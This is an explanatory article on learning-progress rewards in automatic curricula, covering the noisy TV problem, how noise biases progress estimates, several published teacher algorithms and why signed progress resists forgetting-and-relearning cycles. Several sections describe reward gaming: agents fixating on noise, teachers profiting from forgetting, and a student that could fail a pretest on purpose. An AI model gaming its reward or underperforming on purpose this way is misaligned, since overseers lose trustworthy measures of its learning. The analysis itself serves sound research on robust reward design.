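# Learning-progress rewards in automatic curricula and how they are gamed

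## What is an automatic curriculum, and why reward progress?

An automatic curriculum is a machine learning method in which one program, the teacher, chooses or invents the tasks that another program, the student, practises. The teacher adjusts its choices as the student changes, much as a tutor stops setting exercises that a pupil can already do. Engineers can also order the tasks by hand, but Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argued in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that this becomes impractical, because somebody has to design easier versions of every task, with a reward for each task, and because people often misjudge which version a robot will find easy. An automatic teacher spares them that work but needs its own score, which is high when it has chosen well. Many systems use the student's measured improvement, called learning progress, as this score.

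### One student and four tasks

Most students in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For example, a simulated robot arm might have to move a wooden block to a painted mark on a table. At each moment, the arm receives a description of its situation (the angles of its joints and the position of the block) and selects a movement. The rule that maps situations to movements is its policy. The arm receives a reward of 1 when the block reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that movements that led to reward become more frequent. If the arm succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, its success rate on that task is 20%.

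An untrained arm moves at random and hardly ever carries a block to a mark, so nearly every attempt earns a reward of 0 and gives the arm little to learn from. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls such sparse rewards a major obstacle to efficient exploration. The arm can succeed at easier tasks first, provided that the teacher picks them well.

Suppose the teacher can assign the arm four tasks: touch the block, push the block onto the mark, press whichever of two buttons is about to light up, or try to lift a second block that is bolted to the table. A random number generator decides which button lights up. The teacher tests the arm on a task, lets it practise that task for an hour and tests it again. The numbers below are invented.

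| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Failure after practice | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the block | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| Push the block onto the mark | 20% | 35% | 65% | +15 points |
| Press the button about to light up | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lift the bolted block | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose a teacher can assign a robot arm one of three tasks: touching a block, pushing it, or moving a block that is bolted down. If the teacher is rewarded for the arm's failure rate, it assigns the bolted block, because the arm always fails at it and no other task can give a higher reward. If the teacher is rewarded for the success rate, it assigns touching, and the arm keeps repeating what it can already do. If the teacher is rewarded for the change in success rate between a test before practice and one after, only pushing gives any reward, because the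 arm improves only at that task.

The teacher's choice of task also changes automatically as the arm learns. Once the arm pushes the block to the mark nearly every time, its results stop changing and the teacher's reward for that task falls to zero. By then the arm may push accurately enough to start learning another task, such as stacking two blocks. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, describe the same pattern for four imagined activities. A learner that follows progress skips the activity that is too easy and the one that is too hard, begins with the one that improves fastest, and turns to the remaining one when the first levels off. They prefer this to a rule that selects "intermediate" difficulty, because the word is hard to define and because a situation of intermediate novelty or complexity may contain nothing to learn. The button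 task, at a steady 50%, is an example.

The teacher can find out whether a task yields progress only by having the arm practice it, so it has to assign unpromising tasks now and then. If performance doesn't change, the teacher can't tell the bolted block from a task that the arm could start learning next week.

### The noisy TV

Without the bolted block, the teacher rewarded for failures behaves sensibly for a while. It assigns pushing, where the arm fails 65% of the time but improves with practice. Once that failure rate drops below 50%, the teacher switches permanently to the buttons, where the arm fails 50% of the time no matter how much it practices.

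Researchers call this trap the noisy TV problem. The name comes from work on curiosity in machines, where an agent explores without an outside goal and earns reward whenever it wrongly predicts what it will observe next. Large errors usually mark unfamiliar places, so the reward draws the agent towards them. But a television showing static also produces large errors, and these never shrink. The problem arises because prediction error does not separate uncertainty that more data can reduce (epistemic) from uncertainty that it cannot (aleatoric).

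*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested what had been a thought experiment by adding to a simulated maze a TV that changed channels at random when the agent took a particular action. According to the paper, even an agent with a perfect model of its world would keep earning a reward equal to the entropy of the next observation, roughly its average unpredictability, so it would seek out the most random spot it could find. One variant of curiosity is meant to avoid this by considering only things the agent can influence. According to the history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), that variant also proved vulnerable when the agent could change the channel itself.

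A robot that seeks out what it cannot predict can get stuck even without true randomness. Oudeyer and colleagues imagined one that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot lacks the precise knowledge of its own body and the wall that it would need to predict it, so the bounce is as unpredictable to the robot as static.

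A reward for improvement averages zero on static, because prediction errors there do not fall. Individual measurements still vary, so a teacher can mistake a lucky run for learning, and how well the remedy works depends on how the system measures progress. In 2025 Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. They wrote that most methods for separating uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty it cannot need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data, and that noise dominates exploration in the meantime.

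### From a curious controller to a robot on a play mat

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates his proposal to reward error to 1990 and his proposal to reward improvement to 1991. In the first design, a controller chose actions, a second network (the world model) predicted what would follow, and the controller was rewarded in proportion to the model's mistakes. As the model improved on some part of the environment, the reward there shrank and the controller moved elsewhere, an effect he called boredom. But Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a partly random environment the controller would settle on whatever was inherently unpredictable. He therefore rewarded it for the expected improvement in the reliability of the model's predictions. The controller acts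 as the teacher and the world model as the student, though both are parts of one machine.

Schmidhuber tested the new reward in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error, measured only on the deterministic reactions, fell up to ten times faster than it did under random search. This was the best result in a very small world, and a comparison with random search does not show how much better the new reward was than the old one. Schmidhuber wrote that the principle should apply wherever the task is to select training examples for a learning system, and choosing a curriculum is such a task.

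Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, treat the two rewards as approximations of a single ideal one, the model's current error minus the error that would remain after unlimited training. The 1990 reward in effect sets the remaining error to zero, which is correct only in a fully predictable world. The 1991 reward, in the simple form they analyse, estimates the remaining error from the error just after one training step. They object that both rewards depend only on the latest experience, so a model can get worse at things it learned earlier without losing reward.

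Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner applied the idea to robots and noticed another way it could go wrong. When a robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, its error rate falls, and a system that only compares the present with the recent past will count the fall as learning. They argued that such switches could bring more reward than real improvement in either activity, and that the robot would end up concentrating on switching. Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, groups similar situations into regions, records errors separately for each one, and compares a region only with its own past.

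They first tried it in a simulation similar to the four-task example. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to sounds, and had to predict how far away the toy would be. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second band made it jump to the robot, so the distance was trivial to predict. Sounds in a third band made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After trying everything for about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds that made the toy jump to it. Later it shifted to the more complex case, the sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement.

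The team compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that always chose the action whose result it expected to predict worst. They tested the robots only on the complex sounds, where there was something substantial to learn. The random robot led at first, because the progress-driven robot was still working on the easy sounds and the error-driven robot was spending time in uninteresting situations. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-driven robot switched to the complex sounds and soon overtook the random one. Across 100 repetitions, it reached its final level about 2.6 times sooner than the random robot and its final predictions were somewhat better.

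The better-known experiment used a real robot, a four-legged Sony AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could hit. The AIBO could turn its head, crouch and bite, and swing a leg, but it could not walk. It started with no information about what these movements would do. After each action, it checked its predictions about whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

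In the run that the team describes most fully, the robot began with random actions, then spent a period only moving its head. Next it started biting, and later hitting, in every direction, regardless of where the toy was. It then went back to moving its head, this time around one of the objects. After that, it began aiming its bites at the toy it could bite, often successfully. Finally, it began hitting the other toy accurately, although nobody had programmed biting or hitting a toy as a goal.

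A run on the mat took nearly a day, so the team built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 times in it. The robot went through a period of reliable biting in every run and one of reliable hitting in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs it followed the full progression, looking first, then biting and hitting clumsily before it did either with aim. The sequence is therefore a tendency, and in some runs the robot hit before it bit.

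People may rely on something similar. In *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021), 159 adults each made 250 free choices about which of four families of imaginary creatures to classify. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and feedback on the fourth was random. The statistical model that best explained choices for the most participants combined current competence with two measures of recent change. But this support is limited, because the participants as a group spread their choices almost evenly over the four families, including the unlearnable one, and no single factor explained their behavior.

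### Who could game a progress reward?

An agent rewarded for prediction error collects the highest reward available to it by watching a noisy TV, but its designer wanted it to learn a better model of the world. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while missing what the designer wanted. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls the result in the TV case a "reward-hacking policy", which means nearly the same thing. The agent need not intend anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour brought reward in the past, which here was watching the TV.

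Progress is a better reward specification than error, but it is still computed from test results and can rise when the learner has learned nothing, as with the robot that switches activities. The other ways it could rise depend on which part of the process a program controls.

A teacher that only picks tasks for a separate student cannot change the tests, but its reward may lead it to favour tasks whose scores change for the wrong reasons, such as luck or a skill that the student keeps losing and regaining. A teacher that writes its own tasks, as language models now do in some systems, has more ways to game its reward because it can tailor them to the score.

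A learner that chooses its own practice, like the AIBO, also produces the data from which the system computes its progress. It can therefore make its own error fall. *BAMDP Shaping* describes how, in the TV case, prediction error rises while the agent watches and falls when it looks away. If the system rewarded every fall and ignored every rise, the agent could keep earning reward indefinitely by looking at the screen and away again.

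The student has the most direct control over the teacher's reward, because that reward depends on the student's own test results. If the student deliberately did badly on the first test and well on the second, the teacher would be rewarded for learning that never happened. But a student rewarded only for completing tasks loses reward each time it fails, so it has no incentive to do this unless its reward is tied to the teacher's or one network plays both roles. The robot arm's reward isn't tied to the teacher's, so it gains nothing by failing the first test.

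## How is learning progress measured, and what does noise do to it?

Chance affects both of the test results from which a system computes learning progress. The simplest estimate splits the student's recent attempts at a task into two equal groups, or windows, and compares their success rates. With n attempts in each window,

LP = (successes in the newer window − successes in the older window) / n.

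A student that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task and later in 5 of 10 has made learning progress (LP) of 0.3. Many systems reward the teacher with the absolute value of LP, because a falling score suggests that the student is forgetting a skill and should practise it again.

### A coin flip that looks like progress

Suppose one task is to call a fair coin. Like the button task, it has a steady success rate of 50% and true progress of zero. But two windows of 10 attempts rarely contain the same number of correct calls. The student may call 6 correctly and then 4, for an LP of −0.2, and later 3 and then 6, for an LP of +0.3. Over many repetitions these signed differences average zero, but their absolute values, which cannot cancel, average about 0.18.

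That figure follows from the ordinary statistics of repeated trials. If the student succeeds with probability p, the success rate in one window has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the difference between two windows has twice that. For the coin and n = 10 the variance is 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224. The average size of a roughly bell-shaped fluctuation is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.18. In general, when nothing changes,

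expected absolute LP ≈ 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)).

If the student could never do a task during the older window and now solves it 5% of the time, the older window always contains 0 successes, so the difference is never negative and averages exactly 0.05. A teacher rewarded for absolute progress therefore gets more than three times as much reward from the coin as from a skill the student has just begun to acquire. Repeating the measurement does not correct this, because the coin's average settles at 0.18 instead of zero.

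Larger windows do help:

| Attempts per window | Absolute LP, coin flip | Absolute LP, new skill | Attempts before the first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.05 | 20,000 |

The new skill overtakes the coin at about 130 attempts per window. Beyond that, enlarging the window helps more slowly because noise shrinks only with the square root of the window size, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts.

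Large windows also slow the teacher down. With 1,000 attempts per window and 100 tasks, the student must make 200,000 attempts before the teacher has one reading for every task. The readings also lag behind the student's learning. If the student masters a task in one sudden jump, the difference between the windows grows for the next 1,000 attempts at that task and returns to zero only after 2,000. During that time the teacher keeps assigning a task the student has already mastered. With windows of 10, the delay is 20 attempts.

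Noise is greatest at a success rate of 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Absolute progress measured over short windows is therefore partly a reward for medium difficulty, whether or not the student is learning anything.

### Slopes and neighbouring tasks

A teacher can also fit a straight line through a student's recent scores and use its slope. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) built such a teacher in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, and Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020) describe it in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*. For each task, the teacher keeps the last K scores and computes the slope b of the best-fitting line. It then blends b with its previous estimate:

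β(t) = αb + (1 − α)β(t − 1).

With α = 0.1, each new slope counts for a tenth of the estimate. The teacher ranks the tasks by the absolute value of β. In the best-performing version, the teacher assigned the top task about 90% of the time and a random task otherwise.

The published setting was K = 10, the same as the small windows in the coin example. If each call of the coin scores 0 or 1, ten scores give an average absolute slope of about 0.04 per attempt, which looks like a change of 0.4 between the first attempt and the last. Blending reduces this because it averages signed slopes, so positive and negative slopes can cancel before the teacher takes the absolute value.

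Always favouring the top task makes the noise matter more. If two tasks have nearly equal slopes, one gets 95% of the practice and the other 5%, and noise can determine which. Willems and colleagues instead made each task's probability proportional to its absolute slope, apart from a small share of random choices, and they also removed the blending. They trained 10 agents with each method on two series of grid-world puzzles that involve finding keys, opening doors and picking up objects. Removing the blending left performance about the same, and choosing tasks in proportion to their absolute slopes improved it.

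Both teachers need a list of tasks that the student can repeat. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) dealt with tasks that vary continuously. Its student was a simulated two-legged walker, and a few numbers, such as obstacle height, determined the terrain. Those numbers can take any value in a range, so the walker almost never meets the same course twice, and the teacher usually has no earlier score on that course for comparison.

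The paper's method, ALP-GMM, estimates absolute learning progress (ALP) across the whole space of courses using a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which represents a scatter of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023), a follow-up, describes a version in which the teacher chooses new courses after each batch of N runs. For each recent course, the teacher finds the most similar one in the student's history and takes the difference in reward as the progress. It then fits the clouds to the results and draws the next N courses from them.

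Comparing each attempt with the one on the nearest earlier course gives a window of one attempt. On a coin flip scored 0 or 1, two single attempts differ half the time, so the average absolute progress is 0.5. The earlier course may also have been slightly easier, and then part of the difference comes from the terrain. The 2019 experiments varied the walker's body, the number of terrain parameters and the proportion of unlearnable courses. An obstacle too tall to cross is a mild test of noise, because the walker gets much the same poor result each time. A course whose outcome depended on chance would be a harder test.

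### Measuring progress on a single example

A system with access to the student's internals can measure progress without waiting for windows to fill. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured it after every training step. The students were networks that predicted sequences, such as the next characters of a text. The loss L(x, θ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to the correct answer on example x, so a lower loss means a better prediction. One training step changes the parameters from θ to θ′. The paper compared nine progress signals, five based on the loss and four on the complexity of the network.

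| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Prediction gain | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′), on the example x just used for training |
| Gradient prediction gain | ‖∇L(x, θ)‖², a cheaper approximation of prediction gain |
| Self prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′), on a fresh example x′ of the same task |
| Target prediction gain | The same difference, on an example of the final task |
| Mean prediction gain | The same difference, on an example of a randomly chosen task |
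| Variational complexity gain | KL(P′‖Q′) − KL(P‖Q), the growth in information stored in the weights |
| Gradient variational complexity gain | An approximation of the previous signal from gradients |
| L2 gain | ‖θ′‖² − ‖θ‖², the growth in the squared size of the weights |
| Gradient L2 gain | An approximation of L2 gain from gradients |

The complexity signals are based on the minimum description length principle, under which a network should store more information in its weights only if this compresses the data by more than the amount of information added. If the weights become more complex after an example, the example probably contained a pattern that applies elsewhere. To measure this, the team trained networks that hold a probability distribution P over their weights instead of fixed values. The KL divergence in the table measures how far P has moved from a simple reference distribution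 Q.

Prediction gain rewards every flip of a fair coin, although there is nothing to learn. Suppose a network with one parameter gives heads a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.693 whichever way the coin lands. The coin lands heads, and a small training step raises the probability of heads to 51.25%. The loss on that same flip falls to 0.668, a gain of 0.025. If the coin had landed tails, the step would have lowered the probability of heads and produced the same gain.

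Self prediction gain tests the updated network on a new flip. If this one is also heads, the loss falls by 0.025, and if it is tails, the loss rises by about as much, so the average is practically zero. Graves and colleagues derived the general rule for small training steps of size α:

expected prediction gain = true expected progress + α × (variance of the gradient).

The gradient is the change an example would make to the network's parameters. It varies a lot when examples of the same task push the parameters in different directions, as heads and tails do. If two tasks offer equal true progress, a teacher rewarded for prediction gain favors the noisier one. Prediction gain keeps its sign, so noise can raise the reward even when the measure doesn't take absolute values. Self prediction gain doesn't have this bias, but each reading depends on two random draws, so individual readings fluctuate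 more.

Target prediction gain measures what the designer ultimately cares about. To first order, it equals α times the dot product of the practised example's gradient and the target example's gradient, so a system can also estimate it from how well the two gradients align. Graves and colleagues expected it to fluctuate a lot. They also pointed out that a network early in training may be unable to improve on the hard target at all, and should first practise something it can master.

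### From a progress score to a choice of task

The teacher must use these readings to choose the next task, but it gets a reading only for the task it has just assigned. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

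Graves and colleagues treat each task as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. At each step, the teacher picks a task and trains the network on a batch from that task alone, which makes the measured gain less noisy. It then divides the gain by the batch's processing time, estimated as the length of the longest input. A gain of 0.2 on an input of length 10 comes to 0.02 per unit of time, while a gain of 0.3 on an input of length 100 comes to only 0.003.

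The size of the raw rewards depends on the signal and changes during training, so the teacher rescales them. It keeps a sample of earlier raw rewards and finds their 20th and 80th percentiles. It maps the 20th percentile to −1, the 80th to +1 and values between them in proportion, and clips anything outside that range. If the percentiles are 0 and 0.04, a raw reward of 0.03 becomes 0.5. Because the scale is relative, the highest fifth of the readings would still earn rewards near +1 in a curriculum made up entirely of coin flips.

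An algorithm called Exp3.S then updates a weight w for each task. With N tasks, the probability of choosing task k is

π(k) = (1 − ε) exp(w_k) / Σ exp(w_i) + ε/N.

The second term makes a fraction ε of the choices, here 5%, random. After each step, the algorithm divides the reward by the probability with which it chose the task and adds a small multiple of the result to that task's weight. A reward of 0.5 counts as 10 if the task had a 5% chance of being chosen, and as 1 if it had a 50% chance. Without this correction, a task would build up weight just because the teacher assigned it often. The algorithm also moves a little weight from every task to the others at each step, so a task that was useless early on can still be chosen often later.

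### Which signals sped up learning

The team's first experiment tested whether the signals would steer a curriculum toward structure rather than noise. It used eleven sets of text generated by statistical models of the King James Bible. A setting from 0 to 10 determined how much of the preceding text each character depended on, and higher settings made the text more structured and generally easier to predict. Most of the complexity signals quickly steered the curriculum to the most structured text. The loss-based signals generally did the same, but more slowly and with less certainty. The experiment tested only the signals, since training directly on the most structured text was the fastest way to learn it.

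In the second experiment, a network had to read a random sequence and write it out several times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the hardest was the target. A network trained only on the target learned nothing. With gradient variational complexity gain as the reward, the network reached a solution about twice as fast as it did when tasks were chosen at random. Prediction gain, self prediction gain and target prediction gain were somewhat faster than random choice. L2 gain and the two approximations that need little computation, gradient prediction gain and gradient L2 gain, were much worse than random. The team attributed part of this to the bias that the approximations introduce.

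The third experiment used bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of artificial question about short stories. Prediction gain led to faster learning and more completed tasks than random choice. Self prediction gain helped less, and the other loss-based signals and the L2 signals were no better than random or were worse. This made prediction gain the most consistent signal for ordinarily trained networks, although it is biased towards noise and self prediction gain is not. Because all the questions had learnable answers, a steadier measurement may have been more useful here than an unbiased one. The unbiased measurement could be more useful if some of the tasks were to predict coin flips.

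Graves and colleagues also called choosing tasks at random a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggested that a network trained on all the tasks learns mostly from those where it is improving fastest, which gives it a rough curriculum without a teacher.

### Tasks already learned and tasks out of reach

Even with a noise-free measure of progress, a teacher can waste the student's practice. Willems and colleagues imagined two tasks, A and B, where learning A makes B easier. At first the student fails at both and makes no progress on either, so the teacher splits practice evenly between them, although practice on B is useless until the student has made some headway on A. Later the student is nearly perfect at A but still improving slightly, while its progress on B is zero because it has hardly begun, so the teacher keeps assigning A.

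Both problems appeared in a training run on three puzzles: unlocking a door, unlocking it and picking up a box, and doing both when a ball blocks the door. After the first few thousand steps, the agent had not yet opened a door but was spending 66% of its time on the two harder puzzles, the same share as if it had picked puzzles at random. At around 500,000 steps, it had learned the first two puzzles but was still spending 90% of its time on them.

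Their remedy asks how much of a task the student has mastered. If r is the student's recent average score, and m and M are the lowest and highest averages seen or assumed so far, the mastering rate is

(r − m) / (M − m).

It is near 0 for an unlearned task and near 1 for a learned one. A person also has to supply a diagram showing which tasks should come before which. A task then gets attention in proportion to the product of three factors:

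- the lowest mastering rate among all its prerequisites, raised to the power p;
- δ × (1 − its own mastering rate) + (1 − δ) × its absolute slope, scaled so that the steepest task has a value of 1;
- 1 − the lowest mastering rate among the tasks that directly follow it.

The experiments used p = 6 and δ = 0.6. With these values, a prerequisite at 50% mastery cuts a task's attention to under 2% of what it would otherwise be, and one at 90% cuts it to 53%. The teacher then passes some of each task's attention to its neighbours in the diagram, so the student still revisits easier tasks.

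The mastering-rate teacher did much better than the progress-based teacher on two series of six puzzles, with 10 agents per method. On the three hardest puzzles of the first series, the median score of agents with the progress-based teacher was still near 0 after 10 million steps. With the mastering-rate teacher, at least three quarters of the agents scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps. On the second series, the progress-based teacher never brought its agents to a positive score on any puzzle. But only the mastering-rate teacher was given a diagram of the task order, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the mastering rate and how much from the diagram.

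The remedy does not solve the coin problem either. Suppose the student guesses coin flips and the teacher averages the last 10 scores. The average stays around 0.5, but a lucky streak eventually pushes M up to 0.9. With m at 0, the mastering rate then settles around 0.5/0.9, or 56%, so the teacher treats the coin as a half-learned task and keeps assigning it indefinitely. If the coin is listed as a prerequisite for other tasks, the sixth power reduces their share of practice to almost nothing.

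### Keeping the sign

Hou and colleagues returned to the signed difference, in a method that they call Learning Progress Monitoring. It rewards an agent for exploring and does not assign tasks, but it has the same measurement problem to solve. One network predicts the next observation, and the system retrains it at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. The reward for an action is

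(expected error before the update) − (actual error now),

where each error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Like other signed measures of progress, this averages zero on a noisy TV.

Comparing the network's error with that of one saved earlier copy is simpler than using the expected earlier error, but the result can be negative even when the network has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove this under simplifying assumptions that include independent bell-shaped noise. With the expected earlier error, the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and it is zero exactly when the network has gained none.

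The first test of the reward used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method, which estimates the irreducible noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two cases differently until then. A method that rewards unfamiliar observations never stopped rewarding the random digits more.

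In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent rewarded for learning progress visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar observations was slightly ahead. The learning-progress agent's disadvantage without noise was clearer in Mountain Car, a control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. It covered 76.5% of the possible states, while an agent rewarded for disagreement among several predictors covered 91.2%. With an added action that produced random observations, the learning-progress agent covered 67.0% and the disagreement agent 61.0%. The learning-progress agent's coverage varied widely over its five runs, so that lead could be luck, but noise clearly reduced its coverage less than the disagreement agent's.

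The agent also scored highest in four of six Atari comparisons. On Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero.

### Policy improvement in a language model

A language model may train on tens of thousands of problems, far too many for a teacher to keep a window of scores for each. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table of scores with a second, smaller language model, the curator, which reads the problems and learns to predict which are worth practising. At each step, the curator chooses 256 problems from 2,048 random candidates. The student writes eight answers to each chosen problem, an automatic checker scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the student.

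To estimate progress on a problem, the system does not ask for new answers. It calculates how much more or less likely the updated student would be to write each of the old ones. It multiplies this ratio by the answer's advantage, which is the answer's score minus the average score on that problem, and averages over the answers. Suppose that 2 of the 8 answers are correct. The average score is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. If the update makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.933 times as likely, the estimate is

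(2 × 1.2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.933 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.05,

which matches a rise in the success rate from 25% to 30%. The curator treats this estimate as the payout of a bandit and, as in Exp3.S, corrects for the probability with which it chose the problem.

Reusing the answers removes much of the sampling noise. If the update changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the advantages add up to zero, so the estimate is zero. By contrast, the success rates measured from two fresh sets of eight answers to a problem with a 50% success rate would differ by about 0.2 on average, even if the update changed nothing.

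Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the curator with random choice and two other automatic curricula. The figures below are the best percentages each method reached within 100 training steps.

| Test | Random choice | Better of the two other curricula | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.74 | 58.87 | 62.12 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.12 | 36.00 | 37.62 |
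| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.74 | 27.87 | 36.37 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 83.00 | 81.00 | 81.00 |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 23.33 | 23.33 | 30.00 |

The result on ARC-1D is the strongest. The relative gain of 28.6% on AIME24 is only two more correct answers, 9 against 7 out of 30. Every method in the table is scored by the best of several readings, which favours lucky ones. The curator lengthened training by 9% to 19%, depending on the model and the problems. Results got worse when the team replaced the improvement estimate with the average absolute advantage, which is highest at a success rate of 50% whether or not the student is improving.

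Like prediction gain, the estimate tests the updated student on the same answers that produced the update. The proof that it is unbiased treats the updated student as if it were independent of those answers. If a faulty checker marked answers at random, training would still make the answers marked correct more likely, and the estimate would tend to be positive even though the student had learned nothing. A reliable checker limits this problem because the answers that become more likely are actually correct. Gu and colleagues recommend the method mainly for mathematics, logic puzzles and code, where a program can verify the result.

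## Can forgetting a skill and relearning it earn extra reward?

A student that loses a skill and then recovers it has learned nothing overall, but a progress reward may still credit the teacher for the recovery. Suppose the robot arm pushes the block onto the mark in 90% of its attempts. While the teacher assigns other tasks, the arm's success rate at pushing drops to 50%, and more practice then brings it back to 90%. Signed progress subtracts the drop from the teacher's reward, gains-only progress ignores it, and absolute progress counts it as if it were a rise.

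| Reward | Fall from 0.9 to 0.5 | Return to 0.9 | Total for the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Gains-only progress | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Absolute progress | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.8 |

These figures assume perfect measurement. The same pattern holds over a whole training run. Let G be the sum of all the rises in performance and L the sum of all the falls. Signed progress gives a total reward of G − L, which is the student's real improvement. Gains-only progress gives G, which is the real improvement plus L. Absolute progress gives G + L, which is the real improvement plus 2L. If the arm learns pushing from scratch, reaches 90% and then goes through the cycle ten times, the three rewards total 0.9, 4.9 and 8.9.

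This can happen even if the arm never fails on purpose. A neural network usually stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on one task can overwrite what it learned for another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. A teacher can therefore lower the arm's performance on a task by assigning a different one, then raise it again by returning to the first.

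### Why signed progress cancels out

Let m_t be the student's performance at test t. If the teacher earns m_t − m_(t−1) after each test, its total over T tests is

(m_1 − m_0) + (m_2 − m_1) + … + (m_T − m_(T−1)) = m_T − m_0.

In this telescoping sum, every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The teacher's total reward is therefore the last score minus the first, however often the student forgets and relearns in between.

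Many reinforcement learning algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Because the recovery comes after the fall, the discounted recovery no longer fully cancels the fall, and the teacher's total reward is negative. With γ = 0.9 and one step between the two, the total is −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.04.

For the general case, collect the terms that contain m_t. The reward at step t adds it with weight γ^(t−1), and the reward at the next step subtracts it with weight γ^t. What remains is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1)m_t, so the discounted total over an endless run is

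Σ_(t≥1) γ^(t−1)(m_t − m_(t−1)) = −m_0 + (1 − γ) Σ_(t≥1) γ^(t−1)m_t.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the student's future performance, with the near future weighted most heavily. The teacher earns this average minus the starting performance. If the student starts at 0.9 and stays there, the teacher earns 0. If the student starts at 0.9 and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 forever, the teacher earns −0.21 with γ = 0.9. The same alternation would earn the teacher 1.9 if the reward were gains-only progress and 4 if it were absolute progress.

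Signed progress can still reward a temporary loss that leads to something better. If the arm drops to 0.5 while unlearning a clumsy way of pushing, as it has to, and then reaches 1.0 on the next step, the teacher earns −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.05.

### Reinforcement Teaching and its missing discount

This argument is close to an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

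γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every state. Over an endless run these rewards add up to −Φ(starting state) whatever the learner does, so they cannot make one policy better than another.

*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a teacher that itself learns by reinforcement learning. Each of the teacher's episodes is a student's entire training run, and the state is the student's current parameters. The teacher could therefore learn a long-term strategy, including making the student forget and relearn if that earned more reward. The basic reward is −1 for every step until the student's performance reaches a threshold. Lewandowski and colleagues add the signed change in performance, m(θ′) − m(θ), and state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is potential-based shaping with performance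 as the potential.

Their formula has no γ. Without discounting, it matches the shaping formula exactly. With discounting, it differs by a small amount:

m_t − m_(t−1) = [γm_t − m_(t−1)] + (1 − γ)m_t.

The part in square brackets is true shaping. The rest is a small reward for good performance at each step, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.9. One course leaves the student's performance at 0 until step 100, when it jumps to 0.9. Another raises it to 0.8 on the first step but to 0.9 only on step 101. The basic reward favours the first course by 0.37, but the progress term favours the second by 0.50, so adding it reverses the ranking.

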